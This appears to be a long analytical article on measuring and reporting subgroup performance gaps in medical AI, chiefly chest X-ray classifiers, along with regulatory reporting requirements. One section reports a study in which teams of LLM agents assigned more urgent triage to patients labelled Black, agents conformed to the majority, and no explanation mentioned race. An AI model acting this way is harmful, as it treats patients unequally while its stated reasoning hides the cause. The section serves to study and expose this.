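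In CheXpert, the share of X-rays labeled "no finding" differed widely between patient groups. It was 9% for Black women over 40 and 21% for Black women under 40, compared with 7% and 15% for white women in the same age groups. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that a single threshold should be expected to perform unequally under these conditions.

For example, suppose a borderline appearance is five times as common among normal X-rays as among abnormal ones. Seeing it multiplies the odds that an X-ray is normal by five. For a Black woman over 40, this raises the probability of a normal X-ray from 9% to 33%. For a Black woman under 40, it raises the probability from 21% to 57%. A model that can infer age from the image may learn these probabilities. At a threshold of 50%, it would clear the younger woman and flag the older one, although the suspicious area looks the same in both. It would miss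 every ill woman in the younger group with this appearance and raise a false alarm for every healthy woman in the older group who has it.

Chest X-ray models do pick up such information. Yang and colleagues trained a simple model to predict patients' traits from CheXzero's internal representation. The simple model had an AUROC of 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40, 0.92 for sex and 0.78 for identifying Black patients, whereas radiologists did only slightly better than chance on race. This makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it, since a model may not use all the information in its representation.

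Mislabelling is a more awkward problem. Both audits relied largely on labels that software had extracted from doctors' reports. Suppose that 100 patients in a group are ill but their doctors noticed the illness in only 70. A model that copies the doctors misses the other 30, but it has no missed cases when scored against the recorded labels. A perfect model detects all 100, but 30 of its correct answers count as false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that an unfair model can look fair on such data and a fair one can look unfair. They propose having the images labelled again.

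This is a strong objection to how the audit measured the gap, but it does not explain why the audit found one. Labels that repeat the doctors' oversights make the audit count too few missed illnesses, so the true gap could be larger than the reported one.

Errors by the labelling software could have the opposite effect. When CheXpert's developers compared its labels with those of radiologists, the F1 for "no finding" was only 0.76. If the software wrongly marked 20% of normal X-rays as abnormal in every group, a perfect model would appear to miss illness in 5% of "ill" patients in a group with 21% normal X-rays, but in only 2% in a group with 9%. Labelling errors alone would create this three-point gap, which is much smaller than the 20-point gap between younger and older women but comparable to some of the smaller gaps in the literature.

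Errors in label extraction cannot fully explain the gaps, because Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in the CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled and in the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists labelled each VinDr-CXR training image and five agreed on the labels for each test image.

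### Adjusting for case mix

Groups can also differ in which diseases their ill patients have. In the 2021 audit, the patients whom the classifier wrongly cleared were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion. A group with many lung lesions and few effusions would therefore have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if the classifier detected each disease equally well in every group.

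The severity of a single finding can have the same effect. Suppose a model detects 95% of large effusions and 50% of small ones, whoever the patient is. Large effusions make up 80% of all effusions in Group A and 40% in Group B.

- Recall in Group A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86%
- Recall in Group B: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 68%

Reweighting Group B's cases to match Group A's mix of effusion sizes tests whether case mix explains the 18-point gap. Each large effusion in Group B counts 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 times, and each small one counts 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 times. Group B's reweighted recall is 86%, the same as Group A's, so the model detects effusions of the same size equally well in both groups. The only thing left to explain is why Group B has so many small effusions.

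The reweighted figure of 86% describes a hypothetical Group B with the same mix of effusion sizes as Group A. Patients in the actual Group B have more small effusions, and the model misses 32 of every 100 effusions in this group, compared with 14 in Group A. A hospital that reported only the reweighted figure would conceal this gap.

The adjustment is useful mainly because it helps identify a remedy. If the developer improved recall for small effusions from 50% to 70% in both groups, overall recall would rise to 90% in Group A and 80% in Group B, and the gap would narrow from 18 percentage points to 10. Collecting more X-rays of large effusions from Group B would help very little. The hospital should also ask whether the missed effusions matter, since many small ones need no treatment.

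The adjustment does not always remove the whole gap. If the model detected only 90% of large and 30% of small effusions in Group B, recall in that group would be 54%, and reweighting would raise it to 78%. Case mix would then explain 24 of the 32 points between the groups, and the remaining 8 would need another explanation.

Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. With these weights, 100 effusions in Group B provide only about as much information as 60 unweighted ones. If Group B had no large effusions, no weighting could make up for their absence. Evaluators can also adjust for too much. If one group has more severe disease because its members wait longer for a scan, adjusting for severity removes the effect of the delay from the comparison, even though the delay may be unfair.

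### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

The problem in the effusion example can arise even when the model is not flawed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the best possible predictor, which returns the true probability of illness given everything it can observe about a patient. Even with unlimited and representative data, such a predictor does not generally have the same recall in every group.

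In another invented example, every X-ray looks either suspicious or unremarkable, and 90% of patients with a suspicious X-ray are ill, compared with 20% of those with an unremarkable one. Nothing in an unremarkable X-ray shows whether the patient is among that 20%. The best possible predictor therefore gives each patient a 90% or 20% probability of illness, and the system classifies a patient as ill if the probability is above 50%.

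| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious X-rays | 400 | 100 |
| Unremarkable X-rays | 600 | 900 |
| Ill patients | 480 | 270 |
| Ill patients detected | 360 | 90 |
| Recall | 75% | 33% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 1% |

Every probability is correct in both groups, yet the system misses two thirds of the ill patients in Group B and a quarter of those in Group A. As before, the group with more missed illness has fewer false alarms. More training data would not help, because the images contain no further information. A different threshold would not help much either, since any threshold low enough to detect the remaining patients would flag everybody.

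The groups share calibration, meaning that patients with the same predicted probability are equally likely to be ill in each group. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best predictor for each group always has this property, but usually doesn't have equal recall and specificity across groups.

Any model that isn't given the patient's group will have the same recall and specificity in two groups if illness looks the same in both, health looks the same in both, and only the prevalence differs. A difference in prevalence can create a gap, however, when the image also reveals the group, as chest X-rays do.

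Equal results do not prove fairness either. If patients in Group B have trouble getting an X-ray unless they are very ill, the test set might contain 80% large effusions in both groups. The model that detects 95% of large and 50% of small effusions would then have a recall of 86% in each group. Many Group B patients with small effusions would be missing from the data, and no calculation on the test set could reveal this. If the hospital later offered X-rays to everyone, recall in Group B would fall to 68%. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that when data are biased like this, evaluators have to make explicit assumptions about who is missing and why.

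### What weighted evaluation adds and assumes

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a general version of the reweighting used for effusions, to accompany the ordinary results for each group:

1. Choose a characteristic that might explain the gap, such as the size of the effusion.
2. Weight all patients in the test set so that this characteristic is distributed as it is in the group of interest.
3. Calculate the model's performance on the weighted patients.
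4. Subtract this from the group's actual performance.

A difference near zero means that the characteristic can account for the group's result. In the effusion example, weighting all patients so that 40% have large effusions gives a recall of 68%, the same as Group B's. If Group B's actual recall were 54%, the difference of −14 points would show that something other than effusion size was lowering it. An evaluator can also use the model's own score as the characteristic to test whether the model is equally well calibrated in each group.

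The method relies on correct labels and representative patients. It also cannot distinguish unavoidable errors from correctable ones. A model might miss half of the small effusions because they are barely visible, or because its developers trained it on very few of them. The weighted result is the same either way, so an evaluator who relies on it alone may excuse a poor model. Comparing the model with a better one or with radiologists would help to show which cause is responsible.

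Comparing groups on a few clinical facts, such as the size of the finding, is more informative than comparing them on the whole image. If X-rays revealed a patient's group perfectly, each kind of image would belong to only one group, and differences between images would "explain" any gap.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on US census surveys, not on medical images. Personal characteristics explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. A hospital would still need to find out which characteristics matter for its own patients.

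### Shrinking the gap through training

Some of the gap in chest X-ray models appears avoidable. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data*, generated 565,154 artificial chest X-rays. For each report in their training data, they requested images of both sexes and of four racial and ethnic groups. They trained a classifier first on these images and then on 66,000 real ones.

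Compared with training on real X-rays alone, this raised the AUROC on all five test collections, for example from 0.661 to 0.726 on ChestX-ray14. It also reduced the underdiagnosis gap by 19.3%, which would shrink a gap of 10 points to about eight. The higher AUROC suggests that the original classifier could have been better, so inherent differences between patients were probably not the only cause of the gap.

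The artificial images may also have weakened the link between group and prevalence. Moroianu and colleagues generated images of every sex and race from each report, so disease was about equally common across those groups and a patient's apparent race was less useful to the classifier for predicting it. But they varied age by only five years in either direction, so the link between age and disease remained. Varying age more would be an interesting experiment because the gaps between age groups are so large, though an 80-year-old's disease in a 20-year-old's chest might not be realistic.

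### Overlapping groups and audits that found no gap

Gaps often grow when traits are combined. In the 2021 audit, the classifier missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and its highest miss rates in MIMIC-CXR were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured through Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have higher miss rates, so belonging to two disadvantaged groups does not guarantee a higher rate.

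Comparing two broad groups can also miss gaps that cancel out. If recall were 70% in younger women and older men but 90% in older women and younger men, with equal numbers of cases in each group, it would be 80% for both sexes and both age bands. The 20-point gap would appear only when recall was calculated separately for each combination of sex and age.

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how hard such results are to interpret. One of its models predicts which intensive care patients will die in hospital. Besides AUROC, the paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of recall.

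| Patients | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Men | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Black | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 0.77 |

For Black women, the AUPRC was only 0.36. Part of this apparent deterioration comes from a difference in prevalence. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of death, which was 9% among Black patients and 13% among all patients. The difference in AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, is much smaller.

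Roller and colleagues found that the model performed significantly better for white than for Black patients. They found no significant difference between men and women, Hispanic and white patients, or white and Asian patients. Even the 15-point lead in AUPRC for Hispanic patients was not significant, probably because they made up only 3% of the data.

Other null results deserve more weight. Kale and Bajwa's open models showed no significant gap by sex or age in a test with equal numbers of cases in every group, and the cardiomegaly model had almost the same recall for men and women. Evidently, not all chest X-ray models have gaps between the sexes. But these models had other serious failures, and a model that misses a finding in nearly everyone will show no gap between groups.

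### Changing only the patient's race

Case mix and prevalence complicate every comparison of different patients. With written cases, researchers can avoid this problem by describing the same patient twice and changing only one word. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used this method in *Disparity Laundering*, with 120 cases based on real emergency department records. They asked teams of AI agents to assign each patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

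Each team consisted of five agents running the same model: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama. The agents first answered independently, then revised their answers in two rounds of discussion. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. In different versions of the experiment, each agent could read answers from all the others, from two neighbours, from only the agent before it in a chain, or through a central agent.

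Before discussion, changing "White" to "Black" or the reverse shifted the triage level in 6% to 11% of comparisons, depending on the model. The Black version of the patient got the more urgent level in 462 of these shifts, and the White version in 112. After discussion, the average level was still more urgent for Black patients in all 20 combinations of model and team structure. The gaps were small, ranging from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, and the largest is equivalent to moving seven patients in 100 up by one level.

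The direction of the effect is well supported, although the 20 results are not independent because they all come from the same 120 cases. The claim that team structure determines the size of the gap is less well supported. Structure cannot influence the agents' answers before they communicate, yet the gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four Mistral teams. After discussion, it ranged from 0.019 to 0.069. Most of the variation between structures could therefore be noise.

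An accuracy audit would have missed the effect. On the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the models were typically wrong by 0.7 to 1.0 levels, and this error differed by less than 0.05 between the Black and white versions. Reading the agents' explanations would not have revealed the effect either. When the experiment was repeated with two models, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

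Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", because each decision looks reasonable by itself and the discussion removes visible disagreement. In one case, three of five agents rated the version with a Black patient one level more urgent than the version with a white patient. The other two had rated both versions the same, but they switched to the majority's rating after one round, which made the team's decision unanimous.

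Several obvious remedies failed. Neither adding an instruction to be fair at the final step nor deleting all references to race from that step's input changed the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level. By then, the agents had already turned the race label into different triage numbers. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Removing race before any agent sees the case works because it makes both versions identical, and it hardly changed accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each of the five agents a different version of the patient. When all agents could read one another's answers, this reduced the gap between the agent that saw a Black patient and the one that saw a white patient by 67% to 94%. But the team makes only one decision per patient, so this gap measures disagreement within the team, not a difference in care. Deleting race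 seems simpler when a single word reveals it. Giving the agents different versions might be more useful when race can be inferred from other details, but the experiment did not test that.

Whether the original shift counts as an error depends partly on whether information about a patient's group improves predictions. Pfohl and colleagues note that it can when the group has a higher risk that the other recorded facts do not capture. The triage experiment showed no sign that including the patient's race made decisions more accurate, though 60 cases are too few to rule out a small benefit. Wang and colleagues object to the shift even though it favours a group that other systems underdiagnose, because emergency staff who see one patient sooner must see another later.

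The same models showed no gap between men and women in their final decisions, so an evaluator who compared only these two groups would have passed them.

### An order of checks

Evaluators cannot make such a clean swap with X-rays, so when they find a gap in an imaging system, they have to rule out explanations one at a time. The steps below are in a reasonable order because errors at an early step can invalidate the later ones.

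1. **Labels.** Radiologists who do not know the patients' groups should relabel a random sample of X-rays from each group, including X-rays with the label "no finding". In the emergency data that Roller and colleagues used for a triage model, a manual check found that about 30% of the labels were wrong. If error rates differ between groups, the evaluators need to correct the labels before going any further.
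2. **Counts.** They should then calculate a confidence interval for the gap itself, counting patients and not images. An interval from −2 to 25 points is compatible with no gap and with a very serious one, and more cases will be more useful than more analysis.
3. **Threshold.** Missed illness and false alarms belong side by side. If one is higher and the other lower, the evaluators should compare recall at the same false-alarm rate.
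4. **Case mix.** Next comes recall within each finding and each level of severity. If it is similar across groups, reweighting shows how much of the overall gap the mix explains.
5. **Imaging conditions.** The evaluators should repeat the comparison among X-rays with the same projection, type of machine and hospital. If the gap disappears because one group has more bedside X-rays, they should find out why. Some patients are too ill to stand, but if staff use the portable machine for convenience, the hospital can change that.
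6. **Discrimination.** A gap that remains among similar patients, on similar images and at the same false-alarm rate means that the model is worse at recognising illness in that group. The developer can then look for a misleading cue or add training cases from the group, and until a new version passes the same test, a radiologist should read those patients' X-rays without relying on a negative result.

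## Reporting stratified results

Stratified reporting means publishing results for each finding and each patient group alongside the overall score. These results help patients only if they reach the people who buy, approve and use the system. Most published evaluations leave them out, and readers can't recover them from an average.

### A model results table

Both rows below contain invented numbers for a system that detects pneumothorax. The patients in the second row are also part of the first.

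| Finding and patients | Cases with / without it | Threshold | Recall (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | NPV at 2% prevalence | Missed cases by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, all patients | 200 / 3,800 | 0.30 | 85% (79% to 89%) | 92% (91% to 93%) | 99.7% | 6 of 80 that needed a drain, 24 of 120 that did not |
| Pneumothorax, aged 75 or over | 60 / 1,140 | 0.30 | 70% (57% to 80%) | 95% (94% to 96%) | 99.4% | 5 of 20 that needed a drain, 13 of 40 that did not |

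The system missed 18 of 60 pneumothoraces in older patients and 12 of 140 in younger ones. Recall was 21 percentage points lower in older patients, with an interval from about 10 to 34. Five of the six missed cases that needed a drain were in older patients. At a prevalence of 2%, the negative predictive values for the two groups hardly differ. Older patients also had fewer false alarms, so the shared threshold may explain part of the gap in recall.

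A note under the table should give the software version, the hospitals and dates, who labelled the images, and how the evaluators counted images that the system could not process. The version matters because the manufacturer may update the product after the test, and the results may not apply to the new version.

Case counts let readers check the other figures. In Bissoto and colleagues' table of recorded groups for their cardiomegaly model, X-rays with edema have an accuracy of 0.80, a recall of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.10. These can't all be right, because accuracy is a weighted mean of recall and specificity and must lie between them. The row for lung lesions has the same problem. The researchers probably entered the false-alarm rate in place of specificity in both rows, since specificities of 0.90 for edema and 0.97 for lung lesions would fit the other figures. If the table had included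 the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, any reader could have corrected the mistake.

A subgroup's percentage of the sample is a poor substitute for its patient count. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance includes a hypothetical results summary for a device tested on 25,000 patients, with sensitivity by race, age, equipment and hospital. The summary warns that performance in patients under 40 may not be fully known because they made up only 10% of the sample. But that is 2,500 people. If 20% of them had the disease, as in the whole sample, there would be about 500 cases, enough for a confidence interval of roughly three percentage points either side of the sensitivity estimate. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients made up 0.3% of the sample, or 75 people, of whom about 15 would have the disease at the same rate. The confidence interval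 for their listed sensitivity of 83.6% would run from about 59% to 95%, so the warning would suit this group much better.

### Which rows belong in the headline

Few readers will study 84 recalls, so the main results table should be short. It should have one row for each critical or urgent finding, plus rows for the patient groups specified in advance for those findings in the evaluation plan. Less urgent findings, combinations of traits, scanner models, subtypes and any groups discovered afterwards can go in a supplement. Bedside X-rays probably belong in the main table, because the sickest patients get them.

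The evaluators should settle this list before they see any results, with one exception. A supplementary row should move to the main table if its whole interval lies below the plan's minimum recall. With a minimum of 85%, a supplementary row for the older patients in the example would have moved. If the true recall were exactly 85% in all 84 rows, about two would still move by chance, so the evaluators should mark any moved row as exploratory until new cases confirm its low recall.

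An abstract has room for a sentence such as "The system detected 170 of 200 pneumothoraces, but only 42 of 60 in patients aged 75 or over." Counts per 1,000 patients also work well for readers without statistical training. In the invented FDA summary, 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and the device detects 168 of them and raises 136 false alarms.

### Groups too small to judge

Suppose a test set contains three pneumothoraces in patients from one ethnic minority, and the system detects two. Reporting "recall 67%" would make the result look far more certain than it is, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 94%. Reporting "no significant difference" would be technically true but misleading, because so few cases could hide a large difference. A better entry is "2 of 3 detected, too few to judge", followed by the number of cases needed for a useful estimate.

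If there are no cases from a group, the entry should be "not tested". A dash could mean that there were no patients, that nobody did the analysis, or that somebody did it and left out the result. A hospital that treats many patients from the group can see from "not tested" that it may need to run its own test before buying.

### What studies of commercial products report

An evaluation can describe who was tested, how well the system did for them, or both. "47% of the patients were women" describes only the test set. If a reader also knows what share of the positive cases were women, the most they can work out from overall recall is how low recall for women could be.

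Walston and colleagues examined 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. They found that 392 studies (72%) gave patient counts by sex, age band or ethnicity. Only 83 gave results for such groups, and 77 of those (14% of all the studies) also gave patient counts.

| Trait | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Studies giving numbers and results |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age band | 79 | 40 |
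| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |

Even 77 overstates the number of usable studies. Twenty-seven studies gave results by age without the number of patients in each age band. At most six of these can be outside the 77, so at least 21 of the 77 lack patient counts for their age results. Walston and colleagues also counted patients rather than positive cases, but a reader needs the number of positive cases to judge a recall figure.

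More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results by patient group, but the estimate is imprecise. The odds rose by about 4% a year, with an interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Over ten years, that range runs from a one-third drop in the odds to more than a tripling. Studies did become more likely to describe who was tested.

Company sponsorship also made no significant difference to whether a study published results by patient group. The odds ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.92, so sponsorship could halve the odds or nearly double them. The analysis covered only whether these results were published, so a company could still be choosing the flattering ones. One product, Lunit Insight CXR, had results by patient group in 16 of its 34 studies, while 135 products had only one study each.

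### What approval documents report

Regulators' own documents about the devices they authorise are usually less informative than journal articles. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed US summaries for 691 devices. Only 24% reported recall and 5% reported NPV. Some of these devices don't detect anything, so these measures wouldn't apply to all of them, but many summaries evidently lack even the average across all patients.

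Lin and colleagues found that the share of devices with results by group rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 onwards. This doesn't contradict Walston and colleagues, who looked at journal articles. Companies may have started to give the FDA and the public more detail without changing what they publish in journals. But over the same period, the share of summaries with a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

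Two other US reviews are mainly about who was tested. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered the devices authorised in 2024. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found "sex-specific data" for 29% of devices with a clinical study. This probably refers to the make-up of the test set rather than separate results for men and women, because the methods describe baseline demographics. The review also found that some authorised devices had a high AUROC but a very low recall or specificity.

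*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of 20 products approved in Japan. None of the inserts gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, but three gave them by scanner maker. For one product that detects lung nodules on CT, recall varied only from 65% to 69% between makers, but false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.9 per patient.

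Twelve of the Japanese products had also been tested with doctors, and 11 of their inserts gave separate results for more and less experienced doctors or for different specialties. The manufacturers were clearly able to break down results when they chose to. Kikuchi and colleagues read only the inserts, so the agency's review reports or journal articles may contain more.

| Review | What it covered | Said who was tested | Gave results by patient group |
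|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies | 72% | 15% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 US devices, 1995 to 2023 | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 US devices with a clinical study, to August 2024 | Sex 29%, age 23% (probably) | Unclear |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 US devices, 2024 | Sex 43%, race or ethnicity 15% | Not measured |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese products | None in full | None |

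The percentages in the third column are not directly comparable, because the reviewers used different definitions. None of the five reviews measured how often companies publish recall for each finding.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Four sets of guidelines, with different purposes, are relevant to reporting stratified results. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for articles about prediction models, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups such as sociodemographic ones. Of the four, it comes closest to requiring a stratified table.

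STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, so it is the natural choice for most radiology systems. It extends STARD, an older checklist under which authors report the counts of true and false positives and negatives, confidence intervals, and the severity of disease in the patients tested. They should also separate planned analyses of how accuracy varies from exploratory ones. But the severity of disease across all cases doesn't show how severe the missed cases were, which a hospital needs to know.

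Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge whether a prediction model study is likely to be biased; it is not a reporting checklist. FUTURE-AI (2025) sets out broader principles under which developers should identify possible sources of bias, collect the patient data needed to check for them, and evaluate fairness. Bissoto and colleagues read the recent guidelines as a growing demand for detailed group analyses, but point out that developers often lack the records to do them.

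All four are voluntary unless a journal or funder enforces them, and authors can usually satisfy a checklist by stating that they did not do an analysis. All four also largely let authors choose which groups to report. A specialist society could go further by listing the findings, age bands and imaging conditions that every chest X-ray study should report results for.

### What regulators require

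By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had a general rule in force requiring companies to publish a medical AI system's results for each patient group.

| Rule or document | Status | What it means for group results |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for some devices that mark suspicious areas on images | In force | The test set needs enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each |
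| US guidance on AI devices, January 2025 | Draft | Recommends a planned group analysis and results in the labelling |
| US guidance on planned updates, August 2025 | Final, not binding | Covers updates authorised in advance |
| US discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Request for comments | No duties |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Requires clinical evidence for the intended use |
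| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Instructions for use must cover specific groups where appropriate |

FDA's January 2025 draft would bring the biggest change in the United States. The agency warns that acceptable results in some groups "may mask lower performance in other subgroups". Under the draft, a company should plan its group analysis in advance, give confidence intervals for all results, and describe performance in important groups in the labelling that users see. It should also report group results for each threshold if the device has several.

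The draft is less strict about the number of cases. A company needs enough cases for a statistically sound result in a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group. For other groups, it should include "reasonable numbers of patients". This seems a sensible compromise, since a strict requirement for every group would delay many products, but it works only if the labelling shows how uncertain the results for small groups are.

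FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. It became a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). So it was still a draft in October 2026, and even the final version will be a recommendation. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, but it covers how a company can get future changes to its AI authorised in advance. FDA (2026) has so far only asked for comments on how to assess the risk of generative AI devices, evaluate them and monitor them after sale.

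In Europe, a CE mark shows that a product performs adequately for its intended use. Walston and colleagues stress that it does not show that the product is safe and unbiased for particular groups, and that companies need not publish their evidence in a journal. Windecker and colleagues note that there is also no official public list of CE-marked AI devices comparable to the American list.

The AI Act goes further by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how it performs for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used (Article 13). But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Medical devices most likely fall under the later date, August 2028, which applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The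 phrase "where appropriate" also lets companies argue that a group result is unnecessary.

### Privacy and missing records

A table row with only two or three patients could identify one of them, especially if it combines age, ethnicity and hospital. Evaluators can replace small counts with "fewer than 10" and pool cases from several hospitals. They also have to prevent readers from working out the hidden number by subtraction. If a table shows 200 cases in total and 197 in the other ethnic groups, the hidden row has three. Hiding a second row or rounding the total solves this. The regulator can still see the full figures in confidence.

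Privacy justifies hiding some cells, but it is a weak reason for omitting results by sex or broad age band, because those groups are usually large.

Missing ethnicity records are harder to deal with. Patients may choose not to disclose their ethnicity, and Walston and colleagues consider it impractical to demand more rigorous collection. They suggest that researchers label unknown values clearly and run a second test on a public dataset that records ethnicity. The second test is useful, but the developer may have trained the product on that dataset, and the patients in it may differ from the hospital's own.

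Patients without a recorded ethnicity should have their own row. In the invented FDA summary, the company excluded patients whose age or race was missing. If most patients without a recorded ethnicity are emergency patients, excluding them removes many of the sickest people from every result, including the average. FDA's draft lets a company proceed without demographic data if it explains why the data are missing and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

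### Cost, chance gaps and selective disclosure

Collecting enough positive cases from every group takes a lot of work, as the earlier sample-size calculations show, but breaking down existing results takes little. In Walston and colleagues' review, 307 studies reported how many men and women they had tested but gave no results by sex. Many probably had too few positive cases for a firm conclusion, but publishing the result counts for each sex would have let later researchers combine them across studies.

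Journals often see a test of an existing product as unoriginal, so researchers may have to pay to publish in an open-access journal. Walston and colleagues recommend shared testing laboratories and greater acceptance of validation studies, even those that manufacturers fund. A shared test set would help most with rare findings, because radiologists would label the images only once, rather than again for each product. The laboratories would need to keep the images secret so that nobody could train a model on them.

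Long tables of subgroup results can raise false alarms about bias because some gaps arise by chance. Confidence intervals and a list of subgroups fixed in advance prevent most of these false alarms. Withholding the table would make true gaps harder to detect, since a gap that looks weak in one study may become clear when researchers combine five. The table should prompt an investigation rather than settle whether a system is fair, because a gap may have an innocent explanation and equal results may hide unfair treatment.

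The strongest practical objection to stratified reporting is that a company could publish only the rows with good results, or choose age bands that hide a bad one. Voluntary reporting may also put honest companies at a disadvantage. If one company reports a recall of 70% in older patients and its competitor publishes only an average of 85%, a hospital may buy the competitor's product even though it could be worse for those patients. Hospitals could prevent much of this by requiring the same table for every product in their tenders, with every row present and the empty ones marked "not tested". They should then treat an untested group as an unknown risk instead of assuming that the average applies.

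### Results built on unreliable labels

Breaking down results can make poor labels more damaging. Suppose a system is tested on 10,000 X-rays and has 90% recall and 95% specificity for each of two findings. Suppose also that, for each finding, the labelling software wrongly marks 1% of the X-rays without it as positive.

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 2,000 | 100 |
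| X-rays wrongly labelled positive | 80 | 99 |
| Labelled cases that the system calls positive | 1,804 of 2,080 | 95 of 199 |
| Apparent recall | 87% | 48% |

Half of the cases labeled with the rare finding are mislabeled, and the system appears to miss most of the cases with that label. The pooled recall of 83% is much closer to the truth, so a critic could fairly say that the average is more trustworthy here than the separate scores.

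However, the common finding dominates the average, so it would also hide a real failure on the rare one. It is better to correct the labels where errors do the most damage. Radiologists would need to re-read only 199 images to remove the false cases of the rare finding, plus a random sample of the other X-rays to look for true cases that the software missed. Until then, the table should state that software produced the labels.

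### Effects on purchasing, approval and care

Stratified reporting should help hospitals choose better products, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The five reviews measured what companies and researchers publish, and none tracked how buyers, regulators or doctors used the information.

Indirect evidence shows that separate results can change a decision, but not how often they will. Separate results for pneumothorax would reverse a hospital's choice between MedGemma and Lingshu, and Gurram retrained a model because its recall for that finding was zero. According to the FDA's draft, poor performance in a group could limit the patients for whom a device is authorised.

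Publishing a performance gap between patient groups can influence a regulator, though slowly. The closest precedent may be the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Studies found that it overestimates oxygen more often in people with darker skin, so doctors can miss dangerously low levels. The evidence led the FDA to draft new advice on testing, but Taylor reports that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027.

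Researchers could test how the full table affects purchasing with an experiment in which all hospital buyers consider the same products, but half see only the average scores and half see the full table. Measuring the effect on care would take longer. Hospitals would need to adopt the table at different times, and researchers would need to count missed critical findings in each patient group before and after adoption.
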